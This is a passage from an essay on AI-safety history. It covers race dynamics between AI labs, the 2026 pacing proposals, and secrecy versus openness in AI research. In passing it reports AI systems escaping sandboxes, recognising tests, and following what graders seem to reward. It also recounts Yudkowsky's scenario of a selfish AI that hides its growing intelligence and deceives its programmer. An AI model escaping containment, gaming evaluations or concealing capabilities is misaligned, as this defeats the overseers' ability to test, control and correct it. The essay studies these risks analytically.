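These findings weaken the assumption, which Goertzel and Hanson shared with Yudkowsky, that slow progress would be safe. AI systems can become more capable in small steps while the tests become less useful at the same rate.

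### What would change each side's mind

Yudkowsky's warning concerned an AI able to resist correction by everyone on Earth, and nobody has built one. Until somebody does, both views predict much the same series of survivable failures. Fermi's reactor also stayed below criticality through layer 56. The record so far counts against Yudkowsky's picture of a small project that suddenly leaves all others behind, but much less against his claim that the first mistake with a sufficiently powerful system could be the last.

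Some evidence could come in time to be useful. Supporters of early building should worry if AI keeps doubling the speed of research, each time sooner than the last, or if one company's lead grows from months to more than its rivals can make up. They should worry even more if a new model does something dangerous that its makers believed they had trained out of its predecessors. Yudkowsky's side should become less confident if each doubling takes at least as long as the one before, and if competitors keep catching up.

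A more direct experiment would have one group of researchers secretly give a model a harmful goal and another group try to find it. If the second group kept succeeding as models grew stronger and better at recognising tests, Goertzel would have good evidence that lessons from weak systems carry over to strong ones. If its success rate fell with each generation of models, slow progress would offer little reassurance.

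## Does a careless rival justify going faster?

A team that stops to study its AI may lose to one that doesn't. Yudkowsky heard this objection so often that he discussed it in *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, where he suggested that builders could vividly imagine a rival beating them but not their own mistake killing everyone. Several readers discussed this in the comments.

### The exchange under Yudkowsky's post

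Shane Legg, who had just written a doctoral thesis on superintelligent machines, argued in the comments on *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* that anyone who tried to solve Friendliness without a concrete AGI design would probably miss important things. He added that Yudkowsky's group was one small team among many, attempting a harder version of the problem with fewer of the available methods, and that its work was unlikely to affect the future if it did not finish first. Most AI researchers Legg talked to thought that worrying about AGI safety was "nuts", even if they expected superintelligence within decades. If somebody was going to switch on a superintelligent machine, he preferred one that "will only probably kill us" to one that almost certainly would because its makers had never considered safety.

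Vladimir Nesov, another commenter, answered that there was no point in getting somewhere faster without knowing that the plan led to a good outcome. He would count even a plan with a known 1% chance of success as a design for Friendly AI, and thought people should use it if doom was otherwise 99.9% probable. But he denied that builders could get even that 1% by doing their best at the last minute. He compared them to someone who has found 100 bits of a 150-bit key and hopes to improve the odds by finding ten more. Those ten bits would make a random guess about a thousand times as likely to succeed, but the guess would still have less than a one-in-a-trillion chance.

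Legg assumed that taking some care would make an AI project somewhat safer. Nesov thought that care adds almost no safety until researchers understand the problem, so a fairly careful team would kill everyone just as surely as a careless one. Nobody could test either assumption in 2008, because no AGI existed.

Yudkowsky agreed with Nesov. He said he had already worked out a handful of basic problems that looked like "automatic killers", and that builders wanted to go ahead without understanding even those. He told Legg that researchers had to stop thinking about their rivals and the time pressure, or they would never see what the problem required. That may be good advice for research, but it does not settle when a team should launch.

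The blogger Scott Alexander, writing as Yvain, argued that even with incomplete knowledge, an AI built by Yudkowsky was already more likely to be Friendly than one built by a competitor who had never considered the matter. In his view, Yudkowsky therefore had a reason to continue his safety research only until the last moment when he could still win the race. He asked how much research was enough, and added that someone with no plans to stop before he was completely satisfied must have "a lot of contempt" for his competitors.

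Yudkowsky more or less confirmed this. He wrote that there was an upper limit on "how smart you can be, and still be that stupid", and thought that anyone much cleverer than he had been in 2002 would notice the danger and stop. He admitted that he was generalising from one data point, himself. A later commenter objected that intelligent people can have different values, citing oil executives, and that an institution can pressure a moral person into serving its ends.

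Carl Shulman accepted that a team might sensibly cut back on some precautions if a more reckless one would otherwise win. He said this argument was "not wrong, arms races are nasty", but he objected to people using it in a biased way.

### How long should a careful team wait?

A simple calculation shows how the bias works. Suppose your team could launch an AGI now with a 40% chance that it is safe, or after two more years of work with a 70% chance. A rival's AGI would be safe with a chance of only 10%. If *q* is the chance that the rival finishes first while you wait, then waiting leads to a safe AGI with probability

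0.7 × (1 − *q*) + 0.1 × *q* = 0.7 − 0.6*q*

This is more than 0.4 whenever *q* is below 50%. So a careless rival can justify an early launch, but in this example only if the rival is more likely than not to win within those two years.

Now suppose you have overrated your design, and its real chance of being safe today is 20%. Waiting is then better for any *q* up to 83%. If your forecast was also double what it should have been, so that two more years would raise that chance only to 35%, waiting is still better for any *q* up to 60%. A team that put *q* at 55% would launch based on its own figures, but in both cases it should have waited.

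Underrating the rival has the same effect. If the rival's AGI actually has a 30% chance of being safe, and your own figures are right, the limit rises from 50% to 75%. A team that thinks too well of itself and too badly of its competitors will make both errors, and both will lead it to rush needlessly.

The same calculation explains why Legg and Nesov disagreed. Nesov thought an AGI launched without real understanding would be hardly safer than the rival's. If both have a 10% chance of being safe, you lose nothing by letting the rival go first, so waiting is better unless the rival is certain to win. Legg thought a fairly careful team was enough safer than a careless one to justify racing.

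It also gives Yvain an answer. A team should continue its research as long as another year adds more safety than the risk of losing takes away. If its design has a 70% chance of being safe and another year would raise that to 75%, the team should wait only if the rival's chance of finishing in that year is below about 8%. If the first years of research teach the most, a team should be more patient early on than later.

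But there are other choices besides racing and waiting. Nesov suggested persuading the leading project to let a safety team work on its design, which would take that project out of the race. Another commenter thought a finished theory of Friendliness might be combined with someone else's AGI. The calculation also treats *q* as fixed, although a rival who sees you hurrying may hurry too.

### Founding another competitor

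In 2010 Legg co-founded DeepMind with Demis Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman. The following year he told an interviewer that AI was his "number 1 risk for this century". His 2008 comments give a reason why someone who believed this might still build AGI, though they do not prove this was his motive.

The motive is clearer for OpenAI, which Sam Altman, Elon Musk and others founded in December 2015, nearly two years after Google bought DeepMind. In a May 2015 email to Musk, later released in a lawsuit between them, Altman wrote that almost certainly nothing could stop people from developing AI, so it would be good for "someone other than Google" to do it first. In 2021 Dario Amodei and other former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic. Each new company could hope to be more careful than its predecessors, but it also gave the others another competitor to worry about.

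Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, denies that Anthropic's strategy means "rushing to build safe AI faster than others can build unsafe AI". He wants to show that responsible practices are possible, then use competition for staff and customers to make other companies adopt them. When recruits choose Anthropic because of a particular practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies then become much more interested in it. He admits that this works better for the leading company, and that being ahead speeds up the whole field. But he still applies the racing argument to countries, writing that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first".

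These careers count against Yudkowsky's hope that the most capable builders would see the danger and stop. Many saw the danger but kept building AI, partly because they expected someone worse to build it if they didn't. *OpenAI is begging for someone to slow the AI race* (Curi, Mills and Fried, 2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10%.

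### A model of the race

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, studied what happens when every team reasons about its rivals in this way. In their model, *n* teams compete to build the first AI. Chance gives each team a capability *c* between 0 and *μ*. The team then chooses a safety level *s*, from 0 for no precautions to 1 for complete safety. Its score is *c* − *s*, because precautions slow it down, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. Each team values the possible outcomes as follows:

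- 1 if its own AI succeeds
- 1 − *e* if another team's AI succeeds
- 0 if there is a disaster

The paper calls *e* "enmity", or how much a team dislikes another's victory. At *e* = 0 a team does not care who wins, and at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's victory as bad as a disaster. The larger *μ* is, the more skill matters compared with risk-taking. If *μ* is 10, dropping every precaution makes up for only a tenth of the largest possible gap in skill, but if *μ* is 1, it makes up for the whole gap.

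The paper then looks for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no team can gain by changing its own. In the simplest case, no team knows anybody's capability, including its own, so all choose the same *s* and each has a 1/*n* chance of winning. If one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*μ*. Winning is worth *s* to the team and a rival's win is worth *s*(1 − *e*), so the difference is *se*. The expected gain is therefore *εse*/*μ*. But the team would have won anyway with probability 1/*n*, and in that case it has added *ε* to the risk of disaster, an expected loss of *ε*/*n*. The gain and loss balance when

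*s* = *μ*/(*en*)

or at complete safety if this comes to more than 1. With five teams, an enmity of 1 and *μ* = 1, every team chooses a safety level of 0.2, and the chance of disaster is 80%. All five know the danger exactly, and none of them wants a disaster.

The paper's formulas also cover teams that know only their own capability and teams that know everyone's. For *μ* = 1 they give these chances of disaster:

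| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

The risk always falls when teams are less hostile to each other or when skill matters more to who wins. Adding teams usually raises the risk, except when skill matters a great deal and each team knows only its own capability. In that case only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against more rivals.

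The paper's most surprising result is that the race becomes more dangerous when every team knows all the teams' capabilities. The second-best team can then overtake the leader only by cutting its safety below the leader's by more than the gap in their skill. To deter this, the leader lowers its own safety to the gap divided by the enmity between the teams. If the gap is 0.1 and the enmity is 1, the leader launches with a 90% chance of disaster. Teams that cannot tell how close the race is do not react this way.

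All the teams in this model understand the danger, so none is the careless rival that Legg had in mind. To add one, suppose there are two teams, *μ* is 1, your team has no enmity, and the rival never takes any precautions. Your chance of winning is (1 − *s*)<sup>2</sup>/2, and the chance of a good outcome is that multiplied by *s*. Since you never win with complete safety, and winning with no precautions is a disaster, the best choice is in between, at *s* = 1/3, which gives a good outcome about 7% of the time.

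This supports Legg, since cutting some precautions is better than cutting none. But if the rival also understood the danger, and neither team minded the other winning, both would choose complete safety and avoid disaster. In the model, convincing a careless rival of the danger would help far more than outrunning it.

These percentages depend entirely on the assumptions. Armstrong and colleagues assume that the first AI will be very powerful and that each unit of safety slows a team by the same amount. The teams in their model know exactly how safe they are, which leaves out the overconfidence Shulman had warned about. All the teams have the same level of enmity, and nobody regulates them. In 2017 a LessWrong reader of the paper proposed adding a government regulator and pointed out that teams might need some safety for their AI to work in the real world.

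OpenAI has since found that an accident can slow a company down. Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that the company paused its most advanced training in August 2026 after an unreleased AI system escaped from its sandbox, an isolated test environment. If unsafe systems regularly delay their makers, companies have less to gain from skimping on safety than they do in the model.

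### Agreeing to slow down

OpenAI paused again in September after another escape. Its leaders later said the pause came "at a real competitive cost". So a leading company can slow down alone, at least after an accident. But Curi and colleagues found that AI executives and researchers increasingly saw a race they could not safely slow by themselves. Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, said the country could not pause because "the Chinese won't pause", and that if China pulled ahead, "nothing else matters". Taken literally, that implies an enmity of about 1, the most dangerous value in the 2013 model.

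On 12 September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) proposed that AI companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Independent evaluators inside each company would check that it kept its commitments, and democratic governments would seek a wider agreement with authoritarian ones. He thought a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, because studying the models of that time was like learning human psychology from bacteria, but he argued that an extra year or two could now greatly reduce the risk. In the waiting calculation, this means that two more years could raise the chance of safety much more now than in 2023, though he did not put numbers on it.

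Critics suspected Amodei's motives. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed that commercial racing was dangerous but pointed out that Amodei's company was winning. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, called the companies' request for an antitrust exemption a "ruse". A slowdown may suit whoever is ahead when it begins. That is a good reason to let outsiders set and check the limits, but it does not show that going faster is safe.

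The proposal also led four subscribers to AI services to file a lawsuit within a week, on 18 September (Huamani, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, 2026). They allege that the companies illegally agreed to slow down, mostly on the day when Altman, Musk and Hassabis publicly supported Amodei's essay, and that this would make subscriptions less valuable. They do not object to a company slowing down on its own or, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026), to companies asking the government for regulation.

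Both of the routes they would leave open are difficult. In the 2013 model, a team that becomes more careful on its own mostly makes another team more likely to win, and the Trump administration had largely resisted binding rules. But the plaintiffs' lead lawyer also argued from safety, saying that AI could "kill us all" if profit-making companies controlled safety through private agreements.

On 30 November Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, made their own proposal in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They wanted companies to agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. A company would have to show adequate safeguards before it passed each limit, and the limits could loosen as safety methods improved. They suggested perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text, as a shared measure. But Constantin (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI wants limits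 on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. Without inspection or penalties, each company would still have the same reason to cheat as in the 2013 model.

Anthropic's chief science officer replied four days later in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published the company's own scores and offered to work on shared measures, but he did not think this one was enough. It covers only the first stage of training, before reinforcement learning teaches a model to write code and solve problems, so it misses much of what makes a model capable. He also thought companies could easily game it, and that a limit based on it would push them toward more reinforcement learning. More reinforcement learning could make matters worse,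 since Højmark and colleagues had found that as such training continued, a model's choices depended more on what its grader seemed to reward.

Publishing the scores has another drawback. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledging that the scores give competitors "a clearer picture of where we stand". In the 2013 model, a leader who can see that a rival is close behind cuts its precautions. But companies can hardly verify a limit on scores they keep from each other, and Armstrong and colleagues themselves warned that secrecy could prevent the trust needed for an agreement.

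## Secrecy and openness in AI research

The companies' dispute over publishing test scores is part of an older argument over secrecy, in which the two camps of the early 2000s swapped positions. The Singularity Institute planned an open-source project in 2000 but dropped the idea within months. Goertzel made newcomers to Novamente sign nondisclosure agreements in 2002, then used some of Novamente's code to start the open-source OpenCog in 2008.

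### The case for keeping results private

A published insight about building AGI reaches every builder, including those who take no precautions, and its author cannot take it back. Copying a program requires only computers, which are for sale, whereas someone who steals the plans for a nuclear weapon still needs uranium, which is scarce and which inspectors can track.

Publication may help careless builders more than careful ones. Suppose building an AGI takes ten insights and making it safe takes ten more. If somebody publishes five of the building insights, a careless team has half of its work left, but a careful team still has three quarters. Publishing safety insights helps only the careful team, unless those insights have other uses. The case for secrecy therefore depends partly on whether researchers can tell the two kinds of insight apart.

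When Horgan asked Yudkowsky what he would do as king of the world, Yudkowsky guessed that the obvious thing would be "a Manhattan Project on an island somewhere", with salaries matching those at top hedge funds. People there could work together on parts of the AGI problem without each publication bringing the end of the world closer. He called this an impossible thought experiment and said he saw roughly zero hope of it happening.

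### MIRI tries secrecy

MIRI, formerly the Singularity Institute, adopted a modest version of this in November 2018. Its executive director, Nate Soares, announced in *2018 Update* that most research would be "nondisclosed-by-default", meaning that results would stay inside the organisation unless somebody decided to release them, usually because they expected a specific benefit for safety.

Soares was not sure that the research was dangerous. MIRI was looking for clearer concepts for thinking about safe AI, and he explained what they might do by comparing them to interval arithmetic and probability theory. Interval arithmetic calculates with an upper and a lower bound instead of a single number, so that the user knows how large the error could be. It makes results more trustworthy but does not make computers faster, and if MIRI's concepts were similar, MIRI should spread them as widely as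 possible. Probability theory cannot recognise a cat in a photograph by itself, but it was central to the discovery of machine learning, which can. Publishing concepts of that kind might bring AGI closer. Soares thought it very hard to know what other ideas might follow from an insight five or ten years later, so he favoured "potentially very long delays".

Soares also thought secrecy would make his staff more productive. Researchers who worried that an idea might be dangerous were avoiding whole areas of thought, and they reported thinking more freely in closed rooms and at retreats, where everyone knew that nothing would be repeated outside. The new policy let them develop ideas first and consider whether to publish them later. He did not think outsiders were missing much. He compared MIRI's current work to the notebooks of Michael Faraday, the pioneer of electromagnetism, which most scientists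 could safely ignore until James Clerk Maxwell had condensed the subject into a few equations.

Soares also listed substantial drawbacks. MIRI would find it harder to recruit and judge new researchers, get less outside criticism, and give less help to others working on the same problems. Donors would find it harder to tell whether the work deserved their money. He still expected research to go significantly faster overall. In Axios' *Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes radio silent* (2018), Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, welcomed the step, if only because it would generate data about the consequences.

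In MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy* (2020), Soares wrote that the private research he had been most excited about had "largely failed". It was meant to find new foundations for AI that people could align with human purposes, without relying on the usual way of training neural networks. Neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope left to make it their main work, partly because it was moving too slowly. Soares did not know whether the fault lay in MIRI's execution, the difficulty of the problem or the underlying theory.

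Secrecy may have had nothing to do with the failure, since much ambitious research fails in public too. But outsiders who had never seen the work could not help Soares find out which of his three explanations was right, or learn what to avoid. The trouble with donors did not happen. MIRI had received about $6.4 million by December 2020 and decided, partly for that reason, not to hold its usual winter fundraiser.

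In 2023 MIRI made policy and public communication its main work. Its chief executive, Malo Bourgon, wrote in *MIRI 2024 mission and strategy update* that MIRI wanted governments to agree to halt progress toward AI smarter than humans, and that candour tended to be a good default. MIRI could still keep technical ideas private, because one can warn people about a bomb without telling them how to build it. But a government that wants to check the warning will ask for evidence, and MIRI could offer only the research it was willing to show.

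### Goertzel and Pitt's case for openness

In *Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness*, Goertzel and Pitt (2012) explained why they were building OpenCog in public. They called their preference for openness an intuition and did not claim to have a rigorous argument for it. They thought nobody could balance the risks exactly, because nobody understood how dangerous knowledge spreads through society.

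Their objection to secrecy was partly political. They distrusted "self-appointed elite groups" that claim to know what is best for everyone, however good their members. They also doubted that such a group could keep its secrets. Its leaders might be corrupted, an outside power might take the technology by force, or a member might defect for money, for power or after a quarrel. The Manhattan Project, Yudkowsky's model for his island, failed to keep its secrets. Klaus Fuchs, one of its physicists, passed bomb designs to the Soviet Union, which tested a close copy of the American plutonium bomb in 1949. A secret AGI project could also lose its designs to a rival, without having received the criticism that publication would have brought.

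Goertzel and Pitt thought the main practical benefit of openness was that outsiders could criticize a design. Programmers say that "given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow", a saying known as Linus's law after the founder of Linux. Goertzel and Pitt wrote that private code rarely gets as much scrutiny as public code, and that outside theorists cannot find specific flaws in a design they have never seen. This is a fair objection to anyone who wants builders to prove that their designs are safe but also to keep them private.

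However, finding a flaw is only useful if people then correct it. Users of ordinary software install corrections because they want their computers to work, but a group that has copied an AGI project to make a weapon may not want a correction that makes the system more peaceful. Goertzel and Pitt acknowledged that terrorists might take a copy and develop it privately. They took some comfort in the fact that much dangerous knowledge was already public and terrorists made little use of it, apparently because the people who join such groups have seldom mastered the engineering. But an AGI could do the engineering for them, so their lack of skill would provide less protection as the technology improved.

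### The deletion of Roko's post

In July 2010 Yudkowsky tried to suppress an idea that had already appeared on LessWrong. A user called Roko had written a post, which *Roko's Basilisk or Pascal's?* cites as "Solutions to the Altruists Burden: the Quantum Billionaire Trick", about the kind of AI Yudkowsky had proposed in 2004 to carry out humanity's "collective volition". Roko suggested that such an AI might punish people who had known it could exist but had not done all they could to create it, because fear of this punishment would have given them a reason to help. Anyone who had never heard the argument would be safe. People later named the idea "Roko's basilisk", after the mythical creature that kills with its stare.

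Roko meant this as a reason not to build that kind of AI, and other users quickly rejected his argument. Yudkowsky called him an idiot, deleted the post and banned the topic for several years. According to *Roko's basilisk*, a wiki article on the affair, the ban was part of a general policy against spreading information hazards, ideas that can harm people who learn them. Yudkowsky later explained that he had not believed the argument. He was indignant that Roko thought he had discovered an idea that would get its readers tortured and immediately published it to the whole internet. He also regretted shouting, since it made people think he agreed with Roko. The idea may also have caused more ordinary harm, as Roko had mentioned that one person at the Institute was having terrible nightmares about it.

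According to the wiki article, the ban had the "opposite of its intended effect". It aroused curiosity, and it could not stop other websites from describing the post. Many writers on those sites assumed that Yudkowsky had banned the argument because LessWrong's users believed it. The users could not easily correct this, because the ban also covered explanations of why the argument was wrong.

Some readers defended the deletion. They argued that people usually censor information because it embarrasses them or would help others do something they dislike, and that neither reason applied to this post. If the argument was false, they reasoned, deleting it did little harm, and if it was true, no informed person would want to read it. Others answered that false arguments are often worth discussing because doing so teaches people to recognise the mistake.

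The defenders could not give their full reasons without repeating the idea they wanted to suppress, so they had to ask for trust. Critics replied that a good public reputation could not settle the matter. Suppose an honest group would delete a post because it is dangerous, and a dishonest group would delete an embarrassing post and call it dangerous. Outsiders would see the same deletion and hear the same explanation either way. If they already thought the group was 80% likely to be honest, they should still think so, with no reason to trust it more. One reader added that almost anything could be excused by saying that the alternative might increase the chance of an unfriendly AI.

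This was a poor test of whether people can keep AGI designs secret, because the post was public before Yudkowsky deleted it. Under its later policy, MIRI avoided that mistake by deciding what to release before anyone outside had seen it. But outsiders could not check MIRI's reasons in 2018, just as LessWrong's readers could not check Yudkowsky's in 2010.

### Bostrom separates the kinds of openness

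The founding of OpenAI in December 2015 brought the question to a wider public. Krakovna (2016), in *Clopen AI*, asked which aspects of AI research should be open and which closed, instead of treating openness as a single choice. The most detailed answer came from Bostrom, in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, which the journal *Global Policy* published in 2017. He considered what happens when a laboratory shares different things:

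| What the laboratory shares | Main benefit | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| Science and source code | Useful techniques spread, and one group is less likely to control AI | The leader has less time to stop and make its AI safe |
| Safety methods | Everyone can use them, and outsiders can improve them | They may reveal too much about how the AI works |
| Capabilities and forecasts | Governments and the public can prepare | Rivals may race harder |
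| Goals and governance | Rivals have more reason to trust one another | Little |

Bostrom thought that almost any increase in openness would do more good than harm in the short run. Free code lets more people use existing techniques at very little cost. A law that forced all companies to be open might discourage investment, because they would profit less from their discoveries. But a single laboratory that chose to be more open would probably speed up progress. Companies also have a selfish reason to publish, since talented young researchers prefer employers who let them show what they can do.

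The long-run danger of openness is that it makes the race closer. If every team has the same algorithms, only computing power and data separate them, so more teams end up close to the front. Bostrom imagined a control mechanism that takes six months to design, install and test once the rest of the AI is finished. A developer with an eight-month lead can do this work and still finish first, but not if publication has cut the lead to four months. A developer would also need a large enough lead to use a safety measure that makes its AI run a hundred times more slowly and still finish first.

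Bostrom also expected a large enough group of competitors to include at least one that would go ahead without proper safeguards. If each team independently has a 10% chance of being that reckless, the chance of at least one reckless team is 19% with two teams and 65% with ten.

Elon Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI, had defended openness in an interview that Bostrom quotes, saying that the best defence against misuse was to "empower as many people as possible to have AI", so that no small group could dominate the rest. Bostrom agreed that openness made such domination less likely, but he doubted that many AIs would keep each other under control. Laboratories that share code may build the same flaw into all their systems. Competing AIs also might not protect people, just as competition among modern humans did little for the other human species that once shared the planet.

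It is also unclear who would gain power from shared algorithms. If AGI needs huge amounts of computing power, sharing would favour governments and rich companies, which can buy it. If AGI needs only one more clever idea, sharing would favour small groups, which could add that idea to everyone else's work. Without sharing, each group would have to make every discovery itself, and the largest would usually win.

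Bostrom did see a reason why the outside scrutiny Goertzel and Pitt favored might help safety more than capability. It is easy to see when a program cannot do its job, but a program can be unsafe for a long time before anyone notices. Builders can therefore deceive themselves more easily about safety than about capability, and have more to gain from outside critics of their safety work. He concluded that outsiders should be able to contribute to that work and supervise a project's plans and goals, and that they could do much of this without the full source code.

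His answer also depends on timing. Most of what a laboratory publishes decades before AGI would have spread anyway by the time the race became dangerous. A laboratory could therefore publish early and become secretive later, gaining the benefits of openness without its worst drawback. But a laboratory that is free to become secretive later has made no binding promise to share the technology when it matters most.

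### OpenAI becomes less open

In January 2016, a few weeks after OpenAI's launch, its co-founder Ilya Sutskever wrote to Elon Musk and others that it would make sense to become less open as they got closer to building AI. He thought the "open" in the name meant that everyone should benefit from AI, and that they did not have to share all the science. Musk replied "Yup". OpenAI made the exchange public in 2024, during its dispute with Musk.

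In its 2018 charter, OpenAI predicted that "safety and security concerns will reduce our traditional publishing". In February 2019 it withheld the largest version of GPT-2, a program that wrote passable English prose, fearing that people would use it to produce deceptive text on a large scale. It released the model that November, after finding no strong evidence of misuse. In its March 2023 report on GPT-4, OpenAI left out the model's size, design and training data, citing both competition and safety.

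Outsiders cannot easily tell those two reasons apart, because a company that feared careless builders would have left out the same details as one that wanted to protect its profits. The laboratory's early openness had not committed it to keep sharing either. Bostrom had pointed out that openness could not be a lasting commitment if the laboratory was free to reverse it.

Independent safety researchers were among those who lost access. *Has private AGI research made independent safety research*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, asked whether these researchers now knew too little about the leading laboratories' work to be useful. It suggested that one or more safety laboratories might admit outsiders who signed a nondisclosure agreement, promised not to compete and accepted limits on publishing.

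### Open weights

Other companies now publish the weights of their models, which OpenAI usually keeps private. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who has them can run the model. In February 2023 Meta offered the weights of its LLaMA models only to approved researchers, but within about a week somebody had posted them online. Meta released the next version openly. The Chinese company DeepSeek published the weights of its R1 model in January 2025, and R1 scored close to OpenAI's best public model in mathematics and programming. That August, OpenAI released the weights of two models, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2.

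Open weights let researchers experiment on a model without asking its maker, whereas Højmark and colleagues needed copies of o3 that only OpenAI could supply. But open weights give outsiders less than Goertzel and Pitt had in mind. A programmer can read OpenCog's source code to see what it is supposed to do, while nobody can find out what goals a model has just by reading the billions of numbers in its weights.

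Misuse is harder to control with open-weight models. A company that runs a closed model can watch for suspicious requests and ban the customers who send them. Someone who has downloaded a model can run it in private and retrain it to stop refusing harmful requests, and its maker cannot recall it. After the Mythos 5 incident of July 2026, UK AISI could restrict internet access in its own tests, but nobody could impose that precaution on everyone who had downloaded an open-weight model with the same abilities.

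The danger of publishing a model depends on whether attackers or defenders gain more from its abilities. In hacking, defenders can use the same model to find and repair faults in their own software, although many will be slow to install the repairs. Engineered diseases are a harder case. Bostrom worried about a microbe that is cheap to design but far too expensive to protect against, because then the number of people with the technology matters more than the good intentions of most of them. A company could reasonably publish a model that is good at programming but refuse to publish one that could help design such a microbe.

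Secrecy at the leading laboratories can delay the spread of an ability, but it can prevent that spread only if everyone else also keeps quiet or falls permanently behind. If open-weight models take six months to match the best closed ones, then at the doubling time Greenblatt estimated for 2025, the closed models could manage tasks about two and a half times as long as the open ones. The public would have six months to prepare, but that time would be useful only if somebody outside the laboratories knew what the closed models could do.

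### Assessors inside the laboratories

For several years, laboratories had let outsiders test some models before release. The group that became METR, for example, examined GPT-4 before OpenAI released it in March 2023. By 2026 some assessors could see much more than a finished model but faced limits on what they could publish, an arrangement close to the partial openness Bostrom had recommended. METR's investigators at Anthropic saw internal surveys as well as unreleased models, but the company kept most of the evidence they found most informative out of the published report.

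LessWrong's readers had no such outside assessor in 2010. Readers of METR's report could not examine the missing evidence either, but they knew that people outside the company had seen it and had said openly how much was missing. Outsiders can now see a difference between an honest company and a dishonest one, provided that the assessor is free to publish a bad verdict.

The limits on publication therefore matter more than the amount of access. If a company can remove a description of its training methods, readers lose some of the reasons for a verdict but still learn the verdict. If it can also remove the verdict, or delay it until after a dangerous model has been released, readers must again trust the company. An assessor that depends on the company for future access may also soften its criticism without being asked. UK AISI publicly disagreed with Anthropic over whether newer models had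 improved or had merely recognised a test, so access does not always have this effect, though UK AISI is a government body.

Goertzel and Pitt's objection to small elites also applies to assessors, because the public has to trust a few people who have seen evidence it isn't allowed to see. A laboratory could reduce this problem by showing the same evidence to several assessors, including some it didn't choose, and letting each publish a separate conclusion. The laboratory would not reveal any more of its methods to competitors by doing this, though each additional assessor might leak them.

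## Accusing rivals of endangering everyone

Publishing OpenCog's code did not win over people who feared AGI. When Goertzel wrote about the project on his blog in 2010, readers influenced by the Singularity Institute commented that creating an AGI without a proof of Friendliness amounted to killing everybody, and that they hoped his work would fail. One wrote that anyone who went ahead without being "100% sure that it's safe" was "committing the Holocaust". In his October essay for IEET, Goertzel guessed that this commenter had no direct tie to the Institute, but said that a whole group had written similar comments and that others had emailed him privately.

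He held no grudge against the Institute, and in the same essay he thanked it for inviting people who disagreed with it, including him, to speak at its conferences. But he thought the Scary Idea differed from other unpopular theories, including his own about AGI, because it meant telling whole research fields that they would kill everybody if they succeeded. He thought the idea would do harm if it spread, and was glad that few people believed it.

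### The line about Novamente

The accusation that critics remembered longest was about Novamente, OpenCog's predecessor: "if Novamente should ever cross the finish line, we all die." People know it from a later LessWrong thread, where a reader attributed it to Yudkowsky and dated it to January 2005. In that reader's version, Yudkowsky added that he believed this, or he would be working for Goertzel "this instant". A critic who later used the line against the Institute left out that addition. With it, the remark is both a prediction of what would happen if Novamente succeeded and an explanation of why Yudkowsky had not joined.

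Novamente was still far from finished. A few weeks earlier, in *Artificial General Intelligence Research*, Goertzel (2004) had forwarded to SL4 an appeal for $80,000. The money would fund work toward the next milestone, planned for the end of 2005, when Novamente would control a body in a simulated world and talk to other characters there. Goertzel complained that the team was living on small consulting jobs and could not afford a full-time staff, and that neither society nor the AI profession was "at all supportive" of the quest for AGI.

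Yudkowsky had described what he feared in an earlier argument with Goertzel on the AGI list. He imagined a programmer who thinks that morality is rational self-interest and that AIs improve slowly, and who therefore builds a completely selfish AI. While the AI is weak, it cooperates with the programmer because it benefits from doing so, and he sees just the progress he expected. Once it is smarter than he is, it no longer needs him and can hide how smart it has become. It offers to design a better antibiotic if he lets it experiment with proteins, and a year later it has turned the solar system into computer hardware.

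Goertzel accepted that this could happen, but said that nothing Yudkowsky had written supported even an intuitive estimate of how likely it was. Yudkowsky conceded that his confidence came from theory he had not published. He proposed a test using AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal AI by the computer scientist Marcus Hutter. He asked whether Goertzel would accept a practice defeat if Yudkowsky could show that Goertzel's methods would lead AIXI to wipe out humanity, and Goertzel had not noticed. Goertzel, who was about to leave for a funding meeting, answered that what he spotted about AIXI in a spare moment showed little about what his team would spot in Novamente, which they understood far better.

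In the same month as the Novamente line, Yudkowsky (2005), in *Technical definitions of FAI*, explained how much assurance he wanted. He asked for a model of the AI that put essentially all of the probability on Friendly outcomes, and mentioned a mechanical computer part for which Drexler had calculated a failure probability of 10<sup>-64</sup>. He divided the work into four problems:

1. Specify a class of properties that someone could prove a self-improving AI would keep.
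2. Design an AI that proves it will keep one of them.
3. Find a reliable way to turn what people intend into such a property.
4. "Intend something good."

Yudkowsky was still trying to work out how to check an AI's goals against what its programmers had meant, and suggested that perhaps 90% confidence would be enough for that step. Even his ideal fell short of the certainty that the commenter demanded of Goertzel five years later. Since nobody had solved the four problems, any AGI that Yudkowsky finished in 2005 would also have failed that standard.

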